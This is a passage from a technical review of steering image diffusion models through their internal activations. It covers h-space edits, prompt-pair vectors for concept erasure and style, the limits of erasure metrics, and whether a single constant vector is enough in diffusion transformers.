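| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (sex) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (sex) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (sex) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Three of the five original vectors changed another attribute more than the intended one. After the correction, every vector changed its intended attribute most, though sometimes by a tiny margin. The correction hardly reduced the age edit's effect on glasses, which had been 0.40, and increased the glasses edit's effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36. Perpendicular directions can still have linked effects on the picture, as in StyleGAN's intermediate space. Some of the remaining side effects may also come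 from CLIP, if it associates old faces with glasses whether or not any are visible.

Haas and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to the h-space activations at each step. As in GANSpace, some leading components had clear meanings, including pose, age and sex. Most of these components changed the whole face, and smiling was the only local change they saw. To find more local changes, they looked for the directions that most change the predicted picture for one particular face. For small moves, these are the leading eigenvectors of *J*ₜᵀ*J*ₜ, where the Jacobian *J*ₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the h-space activations. SeFa performs a similar calculation on a GAN's first layer, but here the matrix depends on the image and the step.

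The Jacobian directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. A user can also mark a region and search for the directions that change it most. Each direction came from one face but made similar changes to other faces, which supports the claim that shifts transfer between images. Both unsupervised methods gave less interpretable directions in models trained on churches and bedrooms. Haas and colleagues think this is because these images are less structured than aligned faces, in which the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place.

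They also showed that h-space only partly determines the picture. They swapped the h-space activations of two generated faces at every step while keeping the starting noise and all later random noise fixed. High-level features such as sex moved with the activations, but the backgrounds did not. The skip connections carry information from the noisy image past the bottleneck, so a vector added in h-space has limited control over anything that reaches the output through them. Kwon and colleagues likewise report that Asyrp seldom changes the overall style or objects at the edge of the picture.

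### Directions learned without labels

Principal components may not correspond to separate attributes. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead trained a set of shifts to be easy to tell apart. Their system generates a picture with and without a randomly chosen shift, applied at a random strength, and a second network predicts the shift and its strength from the two pictures. Without a further constraint, the system solved this task by turning every picture into a fixed, meaningless pattern, so they added a discriminator that penalises unrealistic results.

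Sixteen people with a background in computer vision then judged the directions. A direction passed only if the change it produced was smooth, easy to interpret and consistent across eight examples.

| Images | Directions trained | Shift correctly identified by the network | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 77% | 52% |
| Anime faces | 128 | 85% | 36% |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 93% | 28% |
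| Dogs | 256 | 87% | 31% |

The network could identify celebrity-face shifts almost perfectly, but people found fewer than a third of them meaningful. This low share is not surprising, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained more directions than the number of attributes they expected to find. Image quality changed little. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 15.79 to 16.70 for celebrity faces and fell from 13.24 to 12.65 for dogs.

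### Local directions and curved paths

*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses h-space to measure distances between noisy images. If *J* here is the matrix of derivatives of the h-space activations with respect to the noisy image, a small move *v* has squared length *v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv*. A move is therefore long if it changes the h-space activations a lot, even if it alters few pixels. This measure of length is called a pullback metric in Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces. The directions that are longest by this measure form a local basis, which changes from point to point because *J* does.

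The paper finds that these local structures resemble one another at different denoising steps if the model was trained on aligned images, such as celebrity faces or flowers. In text-to-image models, similar prompts also produce similar structures. This is consistent with one shared direction working well for faces, but it gives no reason to expect one to work for less uniform images. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier version of the approach that averaged local directions from many images to get a global one. They say this failed for many interesting attributes. To keep the picture realistic, stronger edits also required geodesic shooting, which repeatedly takes a small step and recalculates the direction.

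A recent application to privacy raises the same question about h-space itself. Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025), in *FLUID*, replace the identity of a face while trying to preserve age, sex and expression, so that the result does not look anonymised. They observe that h-space activations lie near the surface of a sphere. Adding a vector takes an activation off that surface, and they suspect that linear edits seem to work only because later normalisation layers pull it back. Their alternative removes the part of the edit that points towards or away from the centre, then rotates the activation:

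*h′* = ‖*h*‖ (cos *θ* · *u* + sin *θ* · *d*)

Here *u* is the activation scaled to length one, *d* is the remaining edit direction and *θ* sets the strength. Suppose the activation is (5, 0) and the edit points along (0, 1). Adding 5 units of the edit gives (5, 5) and increases the length to 7.07, while rotating by 45 degrees gives (3.54, 3.54) and keeps the length at 5.

Park and colleagues test both kinds of edit and report a better balance between hiding identity and preserving other attributes than existing methods. They optimise a new direction for every face because they treat identity as specific to the individual, so their results support editing in h-space but don't show that one direction works for everyone. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) continue the work on curved geometry in diffusion models.

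### Fair and safe text-to-image generation

Most of these experiments used models that generate one kind of image without a prompt. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) extends this kind of editing to Stable Diffusion. To find a vector for "female", its method generates images from the prompt "a female face". It then gives the model a prompt without the word "female" and trains a vector in h-space to help the model reconstruct those images. The model's weights stay fixed, so the vector has to supply the information missing from the prompt. The method requires neither CLIP nor labelled photographs.

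The paper uses such vectors to balance the groups in generated images, to avoid unsafe content, and to strengthen responsible instructions already in a prompt. As with any contrast set, the vector can also pick up features that often accompany the concept, here perhaps long hair and make-up. Counting the men and women in the images would not reveal this, so a fairness test should also check how varied the people within each group look.

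More recent work uses h-space to study models as well as to edit images. *SCALEX* (2025) matches its directions to text prompts to look for bias on a large scale, and *CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the activations for different artists remain in separate clusters at four noise levels. This is evidence that artistic style is separable in h-space, even though Asyrp rarely changed style.

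### Dependence on steps, data and architecture

Even the "global" vector of Kwon and colleagues depends on the denoising schedule. They trained shifts with 40 denoising steps and then generated images with 1,000, so they made each shift 25 times smaller to keep the total the same. A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and the editing interval. They also found that the shifts moved further from the global vector as denoising progressed, and that the vector was less reliable for unfamiliar subjects, which need a longer interval. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, 2026) also treats the semantic space as changing from step to step. No decoder turns a point in that space directly into an image, so the method averages concepts by making whole denoising paths converge.

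Edits are also harder to learn when the training images are varied. Kwon and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, and found that images of the same class did not share a single region of the representation space. One orange, several oranges and a cut orange had different representations, so they had to collect similar images before they could learn an edit. Most of the other experiments avoid this difficulty by using aligned faces, so one vector may work much less well across ordinary photographs than their results suggest.

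H-space exists only in U-Nets, not in diffusion transformers. Even in a U-Net, researchers can also steer other layers, such as the cross-attention layers through which the prompt influences the image.

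## Steering text-to-image models with prompt pairs

In most of the h-space experiments, researchers needed a classifier, labelled faces or a separate training run to find a direction. Text-to-image models take prompts, as language models do, so researchers can write the contrast set in words and reuse the language-model recipe almost unchanged. Most of this work is on concept erasure, which means preventing a model from drawing things such as nudity, a cartoon character or an artist's style.

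### From prompt pairs to vectors

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, steer the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. For each image patch, such a layer compares the patch with every word of the prompt and outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from the words. The network then adds this output to the patch's activation. To find a vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy, the procedure is as follows:

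1. Write 50 pairs of prompts, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco", using class names from ImageNet.
2. Generate an image from each prompt, with the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair, and store the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
3. Average the outputs over all image patches and all pairs, separately for the prompts with and without Snoopy.
4. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length one.

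This gives one unit vector *u* for each layer and step. For abstract concepts such as nudity, Gaintseva and colleagues use 210 pairs, which combine 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings or styles.

Averaging over patches discards the concept's position, so the same vector can apply anywhere in a picture. The Snoopy vector may still include features common to cartoons in general.

The dot product of *u* with a patch's output gives a separate reading for each patch. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Gaintseva and colleagues found high values at the first denoising step on the patches that later became Snoopy, and low values throughout pictures of a dog or Pikachu. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) also use the outputs of attention layers to locate concepts, and found that these outputs give sharper maps than the usual attention weights.

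### Removing the concept from a patch

If *a* is the cross-attention output for one patch, CASteer replaces it with

*a′* = *a* − *β* max(*a · u*, 0) *u*

With *β* = 1, this is projection removal, except that patches with negative readings don't change, because those readings are clipped to zero. The main experiments use *β* = 2, which turns a reading of 3 into −3. This reflection keeps the length of *a* unchanged.

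Suppose the average output is (4, 5, 2) with Snoopy and (1, 1, 2) without. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The paper's printed formula divides by the squared length, 25, which would give a vector of length 0.2 and remove only 4% of the intended amount. The reflection works only with unit vectors, so the formula is presumably a misprint.

| Patch | Output | Reading | *β* = 1, clipped | *β* = 2, clipped | *β* = 2, unclipped |
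|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Snoopy | (5, 0, 2) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | (1.4, −4.8, 2) | (1.4, −4.8, 2) |
| Background | (1, −2, 2) | −1 | (1, −2, 2) | (1, −2, 2) | (2.2, −0.4, 2) |
| Average without Snoopy | (1, 1, 2) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12, 2) | (−0.68, −1.24, 2) | (−0.68, −1.24, 2) |

Without clipping, the reflection changes the background patch's reading from −1 to 1, which adds a little Snoopy to a patch that had none. Clipping prevents this, but it doesn't help the third patch, because an ordinary patch in this example has a reading of 1.4, and the formula treats that as 1.4 units of Snoopy to remove. How much harm this does in a real model depends on how close ordinary readings are to zero.

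Gaintseva and colleagues report that values of *β* below 2 suppress concepts less. Setting the reading to zero therefore does not remove a concept completely, either because images without the concept have nonzero readings or because other directions also carry it.

### Erasure results

Gaintseva and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared CASteer mostly with methods that retrain the model or edit its weights. For nudity, they used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector. They measured general image quality by FID on 30,000 ordinary captions from COCO. The third column below adds up the counts for the detector's more explicit categories.

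| Method | All body parts detected | Female breasts, genitals and buttocks | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 646 | 258 | 14.04 |
| MACE | 109 | 25 | 13.42 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 17.18 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 14.37 |
| CASteer, unclipped | 12 | 9 | 13.28 |
| CASteer, clipped | 7 | 7 | 13.02 |

CASteer has the fewest detections overall, but more than half of the unmodified model's 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits. On the explicit categories, CASteer is about level with SAeUron, and AdvUnlearn does better than both. But AdvUnlearn requires compute-intensive retraining and damages ordinary images more.

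CASteer can also remove several concepts together by averaging their vectors. Applied to seven categories of inappropriate content, this reduced the share of I2P images that a classifier flagged from 48.9% to 25.6%. Receler, the best competing method, reached 27.0% and did better than CASteer in four of the seven categories, including violence and self-harm. CASteer's small overall lead comes mainly from sexual content.

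The test for objects was to remove Snoopy while preserving Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. A CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, so removing Snoopy should lower the score for Snoopy. FID here compares the edited model's images with the original model's, so a low value means the edit changed little.

| Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Mickey | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
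|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.5 | – | – | – |
| SPM | 60.9 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 31.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Receler, weaker regularisation | 45.7 | 143.5 | 68.9 | 42.7 |
| CASteer, clipped | 48.5 | 89.6 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

These figures don't support Gaintseva and colleagues' claim that CASteer leaves other concepts intact. DoCo removed Snoopy almost as thoroughly and changed the other images far less, even those of legislators, which are unrelated to Snoopy. CASteer's images of legislators matched their prompts almost as well as before (60.8, against 61.0), so the model evidently still drew legislators, but different ones.

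CASteer works on a wider range of prompts and concepts than DoCo and SPM. Both of those methods failed to suppress Mickey Mouse when the prompt was "a mouse from Disneyland", and DoCo increased the number of nudity detections to 906. On indirect prompts for Mickey, raters judged that CASteer removed him better in 84% of cases, against 2% for SPM. This makes sense because CASteer responds to the activations a prompt produces, whatever its wording.

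The test of style removal used GPT-4o to identify the artist that each image imitated. After CASteer removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 25% on Van Gogh images and from 95% to 86% on images imitating four other famous artists. When CASteer removed the style of Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, accuracy on McKernan images fell from 80% to 5%, with almost no loss for the other modern artists.

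### Steering the text stream

FLUX.1, a flow model with 12 billion parameters, has no separate cross-attention layers. In its earlier blocks, as in Stable Diffusion 3.5, separate text and image streams exchange information through joint attention. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text stream with a separate mean-difference vector for each word position, computed from 20 prompt pairs for an object and 135 for nudity. It also steers the pooled text embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt and influences every block.

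Konovalova and colleagues add the vector to a block's output, which is the sum of the incoming state and the update the block computes. To see why, suppose the state is a single number. Without the concept, the incoming state is 2 and the update is 1, so the output is 3. With the concept, the incoming state is 5 and the update is 3, so the output is 8. Adding the difference in outputs, 5, to the first output gives 8, while adding only the difference in updates, 2, gives 5, because the incoming states also differed. This argument considers one block alone. If earlier blocks had already shifted the incoming state, steering the update would miss less.

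Steering the block output also worked better in the experiments. In the faster version of FLUX.1, at the higher of two strengths, it left 85 nudity detections and gave an FID of 32.3 on COCO captions, compared with 97 detections and an FID of 34.5 for steering the attention output. The two methods suppressed Snoopy equally well, but steering the block output changed the pictures of all five other subjects less.

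The steering strength depends on the prompt:

*α* = *γ · η · c*

Here *γ* is a fixed base strength, and *c* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the concept, clipped between 0 and an upper limit. The factor *η* comes from a linear classifier that estimates the probability *p* that the current activations contain the concept. It is approximately *p*/(1 − *p*), also with an upper limit, so it is about 4 when *p* is 0.8 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.2. The similarity factor *c* helps when several concepts are active together, since each vector then applies mainly to relevant prompts. For nudity alone, leaving out *c* gave stronger suppression, with 85 detections instead of 105. Including *c* weakens the edit for prompts that lead to nudity without resembling the word.

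Konovalova and colleagues compared SHIFT with several weight-editing methods:

| Test | Unmodified model | Best competing method | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections, faster FLUX.1 | 612 | 342 | 105 |
| Nudity detections, full FLUX.1 | 605 | 173 | 152 |
| Images flagged, seven categories | 40.6% | 33.7% | 14.0% |

The large lead on the faster model may be partly due to poor tuning of the competing methods. Konovalova and colleagues note that several of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion and had no recommended settings for FLUX.1. The lead is much smaller on the full model, where they took the competing methods' results from an earlier paper.

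SHIFT also often failed to remove small details. At the highest strength tested, the share of images with glasses fell from 93% to 52%, with hats from 90% to 48%, and with smiles from 72% to 47%, and the pictures changed considerably. Smiles were among the easiest edits in GANs and h-space, but those tests used aligned faces and the edits did not have to counteract a prompt.

### Where and when to intervene

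*Concept Spaces in the Residual Stream of Diffusion Transformers* (Ohib, Hahn and Malek, in CVF's 2026 workshop collection *How Do Vision Models Work?*) maps how strongly concepts appear at each layer and step of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention. Like Gaintseva and colleagues, Ohib and colleagues average the cross-attention outputs over patches and take mean differences, using 35 prompt pairs. But they divide the vectors of all layers by their combined length. If the differences at two layers have lengths 3 and 4, their combined length is 5, and the scaled vectors have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. Layers where the concept appears more strongly therefore receive a larger push, which matters because the concept's strength varies substantially between layers.

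Adding these vectors made emotions and styles appear gradually. The results often matched or beat naming the concept in the prompt, as measured by CLIP similarity. A vector for surprise, taken from prompts about people, also worked on a cat. Subtracting a vector was much less reliable, and Ohib and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt keeps reinforcing the concept. CASteer's success at removing concepts is compatible with that explanation. It remeasures the concept in every patch, layer and step and subtracts in proportion, whereas a fixed subtraction may be too small in some places and too large in others.

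All three studies intervene on the path from the prompt to the image, but at different points. In CASteer, Gaintseva and colleagues tried several kinds of layer and found cross-attention outputs the most effective, while in SHIFT, Konovalova and colleagues preferred whole block outputs to attention outputs. These findings are compatible because CASteer changes what the image patches receive, whereas SHIFT changes the representation of the prompt itself. Neither study compared the two approaches in the same model.

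The best layer and step probably depend on the concept. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) finds that early layers determine an object's identity, middle layers carry it forward and late layers refine it. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Görgün, Sammani et al., 2025) finds that global properties become fixed early in denoising and human attributes in the middle. An edit that starts late in denoising may therefore fail to change the main object.

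The vector seems to change less over time. SHIFT computes its vectors at the first step and reuses them at all later steps, which worked about as well as computing new ones. CASteer can take its vectors from a version of SDXL that generates an image in one step, then apply them at every step of the ordinary version.

### Methods that learn more

Without clipping, CASteer's edit multiplies the output by the matrix *I* − *βuuᵀ*. The cross-attention block in SDXL ends with a multiplication by a weight matrix *W*, so a developer can build the edit into the weights by replacing *W* with (*I* − *βuuᵀ*)*W* once. The model then runs with no extra computation. *MidSteer* generalises this kind of edit to affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a vector.

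Concept Sliders, a method from 2023, also change the weights, but they do so by training a LoRA adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to *W*, so it has far fewer numbers than *W*. For an age slider, the training target for the prompt "person" is the model's ordinary noise prediction plus a multiple of the difference between its predictions for "old person" and "young person". The adapter learns to produce this shifted prediction from the plain prompt, and the user can then scale the adapter up or down. Concept Sliders use the same contrast as steering, but they build a training target from it instead of averaging it into a vector.

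*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) explains how changing a model's weights differs from adding a constant steering vector. If *z* is a token's input to a layer, a weight change Δ*W* adds Δ*W z*, which varies with the token, while a constant vector adds the same amount to every token. A slider changes weights, so it can learn to treat a face and its background differently. CASteer's edit also varies between patches, but only in how much of one fixed direction it removes. Constant vectors can be trained too, and the same paper does this for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 288,768 numbers in total.

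*SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) trains a small network that turns the prompt into a code of, for example, 16 numbers. The code determines how to rescale and shift the activations at each steered layer. A single number sets the overall strength, and the edit acts mainly in the late denoising steps, when texture and appearance can still change. The method adds artistic styles instead of erasing them, so its results are not directly comparable with CASteer's.

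Wu and Summa compared it with an ordinary LoRA adapter of similar size on Stable Diffusion 1.5, after training both on the same Art Nouveau pictures for 5,000 steps. They matched the two methods by the edited picture's CLIP similarity to the original. Style shift is the increase in the picture's CLIP similarity to the average of reference pictures in the style.

| Similarity to original, SteeringDiffusion | Similarity to original, LoRA | Style shift, SteeringDiffusion | Style shift, LoRA |
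|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

In three comparisons, SteeringDiffusion produced 33%, 41% and 80% more style shift. The 80% comparison is less fair because SteeringDiffusion also changed the picture more. Its style shift kept rising with strength in all four styles tested, while LoRA's began to fall at high strengths. A single fixed direction achieved about 69% of SteeringDiffusion's style shift at the same similarity to the original picture. That direction came from SteeringDiffusion's own edits, so the result doesn't show how well a mean difference from prompt pairs would do.

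A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions, or features, together and approximates an activation as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a positive amount. SAeUron applies SAEs inside the diffusion model, while Concept Steerers applies them to the encoded prompt. Both identify the features that respond to a concept and change their amounts. CASteer with clipping resembles an SAE with only one feature, where max(*a · u*, 0) is the amount and *u* is the direction. Learning thousands of features together could help an SAE separate Snoopy from cartoons in general.

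The nudity test above shows little sign of such a benefit, although Gaintseva and colleagues ran that comparison themselves. They also argue that SAEs are unstable, take a lot of compute to train and may lack a feature for the concept a user wants to remove. *CASL* addresses the last problem by aligning features with labelled concepts, but this gives up part of the appeal of learning without labels.

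### Limits of the erasure metrics

The original definition of the CLIP score multiplies the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings by 2.5, but many researchers leave this factor out. This probably explains most of the difference between the Snoopy scores of the two unmodified models, 78.5 in *CASteer* and 28.0 in *SHIFT*. A low score shows that the picture doesn't match the text, but a badly damaged picture would also score low. CLIP poorly represents which attributes belong to which objects, so the score is also unreliable for checking whether an attribute was removed from one object and left on another.

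A detector count depends on the detector's categories and threshold. NudeNet counted a body part only if its confidence was at least 0.6, so it could miss a partly hidden or distorted body. The totals are counts of body parts, so one image can add more than one to the total. Even a perfect detector could check only the images generated from the chosen prompts and starting noise.

FID describes each set of images by the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of features from an image classifier:

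FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so a few ruined ones among thousands hardly affect it. It also tends to be higher for smaller samples, so values from 5,000 and 30,000 captions are not comparable. When FID compares edited pictures with real photographs, a lower value need not mean better pictures. With seven categories removed, SHIFT lowered FID from 31.6 to 30.4, but the pictures matched their captions less well. When FID instead compares edited pictures with the original model's, any change raises it, even a harmless change of pose. The most informative test of damage therefore uses both kinds of measure together on related concepts, such as Mickey when the target is Snoopy.

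None of these metrics can show that a model has lost a concept. SHIFT doesn't change the weights, and Konovalova and colleagues state that the concept remains in them. They intend the method for hosted services, where the operator controls the steering and users have no access to the weights. Even a permanent weight edit may block only the usual route from a prompt to a concept, and researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly erased concepts.

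## Tests of whether one constant vector is enough in diffusion transformers

Experiments on adding and erasing concepts mostly check whether the concept appears in the finished image. They don't show whether a fixed vector can produce a chosen amount of the concept or, when one vector fails, whether a different fixed vector would have worked. Two 2026 studies of diffusion transformers bear on these questions and seem to contradict each other. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* concludes that a single direction generally cannot take an image through a concept's intermediate states. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* finds that constant vectors reproduce most of what reinforcement learning adds to an image model.

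### Five levels of one concept

The first study uses FLUX.1. For each concept, the researchers wrote five prompts that differ in one phrase, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same starting noise. They recorded what block 18 adds to the image stream at each patch. When they deleted this contribution from all 4,096 patches, the pictures stopped following the level named in the prompt. They then checked whether the average activations for the three middle levels lie on the straight line between the averages for the first and last.

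Let *d* be the displacement from the first level to level *k*, and let *u* be the unit vector pointing from the first level to the last. The residual is the part of *d* that lies off the line:

*ρ* = ‖*d* − (*d · u*)*u*‖ / ‖*d*‖

The residual is 0 if the level lies on the line and 1 if the displacement is perpendicular to it. It exceeded 0.4 at every middle level of every concept and typically exceeded 0.7. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers computed the line from 700 starting noises, measured the residual on different ones, and corrected for noise in the averages.

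The paper takes a *ρ* of 0.7 to mean that "at best 30%" of the displacement lies along the line. That does not follow if *ρ* is a ratio of lengths, as the name "residual norm" suggests, because the part along the line is then √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71 of the displacement's length, by Pythagoras. If *ρ* is a ratio of squared lengths, 30% of the squared length lies along the line, or about 55% of the length. The paper does not print the formula it refers to, so either reading is possible, but the first fits the wording better.

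Even on the first reading, the deviation is large. Simple arrangements of five levels would give these residuals at the middle level:

| Arrangement of the levels | Residual at the middle level |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 |
| Evenly spaced on a quarter circle | 0.38 |
| Evenly spaced on a half circle | 0.71 |
| All five equally far from one another | 0.87 |

A typical concept therefore bends at least as much as a half circle. But the residual isn't much higher in the last arrangement, where the levels have no order. A large residual means that the line misses the middle levels, but they may not form a smooth curve.

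The wording of the prompts may cause some of the bending. "Middle-aged" and "young adult" differ in more than age, since each phrase has its own associations with clothing, expression and style of photograph. Holding clothing and background fixed in the prompts reduces this effect but can't remove it entirely. Some concepts are also unlikely to follow a straight line. Seasons and times of day are cyclical, like the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. A caterpillar becomes a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly, and there is little reason to expect the chrysalis to lie halfway between the two. Hair length and beard length are fairer tests because they are closer to plain quantities.

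The result could also depend on which activation is measured. The study measures only what block 18 adds, but the next block receives the total of this addition and everything from earlier blocks. The additions could follow a curved path even if the totals followed a nearly straight one. Konovalova and colleagues found that steering the text stream of FLUX.1 worked better when they intervened on the total than on the output of attention alone.

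### Steering along a curve

KANSteer, the method that the paper proposes, replaces the line with a learned curve. An encoder *e* turns the activation *x* of a patch into one number, *z* = *e*(*x*), its position along the concept. A decoder *γ* turns any position back into a point in activation space, using a separate learned function of *z* for each of the 3,072 coordinates. The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which consist of such one-variable functions. To steer by an amount *α*, the method moves along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

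*x′* = *x* + *γ*(*z* + *α*) − *γ*(*z*)

If *γ* is a straight line, this reduces to adding *α* times a fixed vector. On the quarter circle of ages described earlier, which runs from young faces at (1, 0) to old faces at (0, 1), the first half of the arc adds (−0.29, 0.71) and the second half adds (−0.71, 0.29). A fixed vector would add (−0.5, 0.5) both times.

The researchers trained the curve to reproduce the differences between all pairs of levels and penalized positions that came out in the wrong order. They fitted a straight direction to the same data. For each method and level, they chose the strength at which the picture best matched that level's prompt, according to a separate image-text model. They compared the results on 600 new starting noises per level.

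| Test | Directional CLIP, line | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, line | FID, curve | Unexplained displacement, line | Unexplained displacement, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster FLUX.1, one step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 | 0.619 | 0.467 |
| Full FLUX.1 | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 0.544 | 0.481 |
| Faster FLUX.1, fitted on levels 1–3 only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 | 0.694 | 0.547 |

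FID here compares the steered pictures with pictures the model generates directly from the level prompts. The last pair of columns gives the share of the change in activations that each fit fails to reproduce. The curve is better on every measure, including on the two levels withheld from it in the last row, so it has not simply overfitted to five points. But it leaves almost half of the change unexplained. The learned curves are only moderately bent. A straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the curve for hair curliness and 86% for facial expression, two of the most curved concepts.

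The example pictures show the failure most clearly. As the researchers increased the strength of the straight vector, straight hair abruptly became curly and a young face abruptly became elderly, whereas KANSteer produced wavy hair and middle-aged faces in between. The jumps are direct evidence against traversability, since the straight vector's outputs skip the intermediate states. They don't identify the cause, however, because the later blocks are nonlinear, and a steady movement at block 18 could have no visible effect until it crosses some threshold.

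### Failures at the end of the path

If curvature were the whole problem, the straight vector should do badly in the middle and recover at the end. A vector that joins the first and last levels must arrive at the last one, whatever the path between them looks like. The paper says that both methods recover the endpoints, but its scores for individual concepts suggest otherwise. Averaging the directional CLIP scores over the ten concepts it tabulates for one-step generation gives the following:

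| Level | Straight vector | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Fifth | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The straight vector trails the curve most at the last level. For hair length, it scored 0.03 at "very long", while the curve scored 0.22. For the butterfly, the scores were 0.01 and 0.11. In both cases the straight vector hardly changed the picture, so it failed to produce the concept, and curvature between the endpoints doesn't explain that failure.

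Another possible explanation is that the researchers fitted the straight vector to the changes between all five levels, so it need not pass through the last one. A vector computed from only the first and last levels might have done better there.

The other problem is that KANSteer differs from the straight vector in both curvature and how it treats each patch. Its displacement depends on each patch's position, so a patch of hair and a patch of wall can receive different vectors at the same strength, while the straight vector is the same everywhere. The comparison of neural-ODE edits with straight paths in GANs had the same problem. To isolate the effect of curvature, the comparison would need a straight direction whose strength varies between patches, as it does in CASteer.

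The pattern across concepts is also weaker than the paper claims. According to the paper, the concepts with the most curved paths gain most from the curve, and age lies close to a line. In one-step generation, the average gain in directional CLIP was about 0.11 for hair curliness, which fits the claim. But the gain was 0.05 for facial expression and the butterfly, which the paper calls curved, and it was the same for age.

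### Constants in place of reinforcement learning

The second study starts from models already improved by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model generates images, an automatic scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated images more likely. The scorer might predict which images people prefer (PickScore and HPSv2.1), read the words in a picture and compare them with the prompt (OCR), or check that the right objects appear in the right numbers and colours (GenEval). A change of weights affects every prompt and token differently, and the gains might depend on this flexibility.

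To test this, the researchers froze the original model and added constant vectors to the outputs of its blocks. Each vector is the same for every prompt, starting noise and token in a stream. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 47 block outputs, counting its image and text streams separately. The model runs twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two results. Each block output has separate vectors for the two runs and for the early and late steps, which makes 47 × 2 × 2 = 188 vectors of 1,536 numbers each. The intervention is therefore much richer than adding one vector at one layer.

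The researchers first computed these vectors as mean differences between two models instead of two groups of prompts. They ran the tuned and original models on the same noisy images, took the difference between their block outputs, and averaged it over prompts, tokens and steps. They worked through the blocks in order, with the earlier vectors already in place, to avoid counting the same change twice.

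They then improved the vectors by velocity matching, which compares what the models predict instead of what happens inside them:

1. Generate images with the tuned model and store them.
2. Add noise to a stored image *x*₀ to reach noise level *t*, which gives *x*ₜ.
3. Ask the tuned model and the steered original model for their velocity predictions on *x*ₜ.
4. Adjust only the steering vectors *s* to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions, and repeat with other images and noise levels.

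In symbols, the vectors minimise the average of

‖*v*(original model with *s*) − *v*(tuned model)‖²

The fitting does not use the scorer. Vectors trained on the score itself could raise it in some new way, so their success would be weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning had changed.

The table shows what share of the tuned model's reward gain each set of vectors recovers on new prompts. The last two rows are for video models.

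| Original model | Reward | Mean difference | Velocity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, trained without a penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1, full | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
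| FLUX.1, full | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
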